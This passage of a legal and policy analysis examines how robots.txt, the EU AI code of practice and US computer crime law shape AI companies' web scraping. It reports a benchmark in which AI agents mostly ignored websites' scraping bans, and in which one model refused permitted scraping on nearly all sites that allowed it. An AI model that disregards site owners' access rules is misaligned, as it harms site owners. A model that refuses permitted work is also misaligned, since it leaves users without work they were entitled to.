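The promise to obey robots.txt is harder to connect with computer crime law than with copyright, because the file does not block anybody. In the EU, a site can use the file to opt out of commercial data mining. In the United States, courts have held that people who put pages on the open web usually give search engines implied permission to index them, and archives permission to keep copies. Lee and colleagues note some suggestion that this permission does not cover sites that use robots.txt to refuse crawlers,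 and they doubt that it covers model training at all, since most writers never imagined that use. Chang and He go further, arguing from the leading case, *Field v. Google*, that courts implicitly expect owners who object to copying to say so in robots.txt. A developer that ignores the file therefore loses an implied-permission argument it might have used in court.

But search companies obeyed robots.txt long before anyone trained a large language model. Site owners wanted visitors, and search companies wanted to stay on good terms with the sites they indexed. AI companies may comply partly because they adopted this custom along with the crawling technology.

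The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains more detailed promises. Under its copyright chapter, companies that sign must:

- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- collect only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web, without circumventing technical measures such as paywalls
- exclude websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers of copyright
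- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies, and give rights holders somewhere to complain.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The copyright chapter contains both the ban on pirate sites, which has nothing to do with unauthorized access, and the ban on circumventing paywalls, which a lawyer worried about hacking would recommend. This is good evidence that copyright law now drives the formal rules, at least in Europe, but weaker evidence of what a company's engineers do.

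### How crawlers and AI agents behave

Chang and He found in an experiment on changes to robots.txt files that website owners are refusing crawlers more often. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues' study of 14,000 web domains, found that within a year, robots.txt rules had fully closed off about 5% of the text in Google's C4 dataset and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

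The latest figures on how many websites prohibit scraping come from *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), which tests whether AI agents respect websites' rules on scraping. It started with the 3,000 most visited websites in February 2026 and excluded adult sites, non-English sites, sites that US visitors could not reach and sites with conditional rules. That left 1,895 sites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service, robots.txt or both.

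| | No ban in robots.txt | Ban in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| No ban in terms of service | 269 | 101 |
| Ban in terms of service | 1,024 | 501 |

A crawler that obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore still break the terms of more than half of these sites. The AI companies promise to follow robots.txt but not terms of service, which sites use more often to refuse crawling. One would expect this if the companies thought that terms of service rarely bind a crawler that has never agreed to them, which is often true under US law. The omission also suggests that they do not see breaking a site's terms as a crime.

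In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Duke University tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. They changed the robots.txt files on university websites and used server logs to track how 130 bots that declared their names, and many anonymous ones, responded. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. This fits OpenAI's warning that robots.txt may not apply when a user asks for a page. The study is limited as evidence about AI developers because one university's websites may not be typical and nobody can tell who operated the anonymous bots.

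SCRAPEBENCH tested AI agents rather than the crawlers that collect training data. The researchers gave six models a tool for fetching web pages and told each to "Scrape the landing page" of every site. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and xAI's Grok 4.2. Newer models have since overtaken all six. An agent complied if it fetched no content from a site that prohibited scraping. The researchers repeated the test with eight versions of the instruction.

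With the plain instruction, five of the six agents almost never followed the site's rules, and Grok followed them 11% of the time. Claude's compliance rose to 40% when the instruction told it to follow the rules. Pasting the rules into the instruction helped more, raising compliance above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

In the strongest version, the researchers pasted the rules, told the agent that the law required it to comply, and warned that failure might break a contract or violate the CFAA. Five agents had their highest scores on this version, from 14% for Qwen to 86% for Claude. The warning may have added little. Claude scored 82% when the researchers pasted the rules and told it to comply without mentioning any law, and GPT scored lower with the warning (61%) than with the pasted rules alone (74%).

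When the researchers told the agents to ignore the rules, Claude refused 99.7% of the time on sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5% of the time on the 269 sites that did not. It was therefore reacting to the instruction rather than to each site's rules. In a comparison, 180 human participants complied about as often as the agents but refused permitted scraping much more often.

The results suggest that the companies behind these models had not trained them to treat a site's terms as a legal barrier. This is only slight evidence against the idea that computer crime law dominates the companies' thinking. Imperial and colleagues counted one visit to a public home page as a violation if the site's terms prohibited scraping. Under hiQ, that visit would almost certainly not violate the CFAA, and a contract claim would need proof that the user had agreed to the terms. A company with excellent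 lawyers could decide that its agent need not refuse such visits. Since the Ninth Circuit's Comet ruling, it could also argue that the user is the visitor when an agent runs in the user's own browser.

### The absence of prosecutions, and other explanations

Nobody appears to have brought a criminal charge against an AI developer for collecting training data, under either computer crime or copyright law. The prosecutions from Swartz to Lawsnote concerned other projects, and the court disputes over training data have been civil. Prosecutors do not usually announce investigations, so there may be some the public does not know about.

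The lack of charges is hard to interpret. Developers might have avoided prosecution by staying off password-protected pages, which would mean the law had deterred them. Prosecutors might equally have decided that companies with large legal departments can settle their own disputes. The Justice Department's 2022 policy also already discouraged charges over terms-of-service violations.

Academic researchers have shown more visible concern about prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a group that wanted to use false accounts to test websites for discrimination sued because it feared prosecution under the CFAA. Brown and colleagues report that a federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that a researcher who breaks a site's terms without breaching technical controls is not criminally liable for doing so. A professor planning such a study has to consider the risk of a criminal record. An AI company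 can spread the decision among managers, engineers and lawyers, and pay damages if it loses a lawsuit, though the individuals who ran the crawler could still face charges.

Contracts and publicity could produce the same conduct even if neither computer crime law nor copyright law were decisive. A company that has opened accounts or bought advertising on a site may avoid scraping it because it has accepted the site's terms. A court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping it. In the Meta messages, employees considered newspapers and regulators as well as judges.

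Technical blocking may matter more than any statute, because a developer that cannot get past it cheaply will stay out whether or not getting past it is a crime. Imperial and colleagues found that around 30% of the sites they studied used protection from companies such as Cloudflare that stopped their scraper from reading even the terms of service, so they had to visit those sites by hand.

The price of data can lead developers either to scrape it or to buy it. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Brown and colleagues put the cost of comparable access at roughly $500,000 a year. They expect high prices and closed interfaces to lead more researchers to scrape. For a large AI company, that is a small sum, and buying data may be cheaper than building a crawler, repairing it whenever the site changes and paying lawyers to defend the scraping.

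The best evidence about motives would be the confidential advice companies get from their own lawyers, but in the United States that advice is normally privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand to see it. The Meta messages became public because they were mostly conversations among employees, and they came from a copyright case in which the writers suing had asked for documents about books. No comparable lawsuit over unauthorized access has yet forced an AI developer to disclose its files, so concern about hacking law could be common inside these companies without leaving any public trace. If an engineer obeys a lawyer's instruction not to run a crawler behind a login, no dataset exists for anyone to find and no website owner has a reason to sue.
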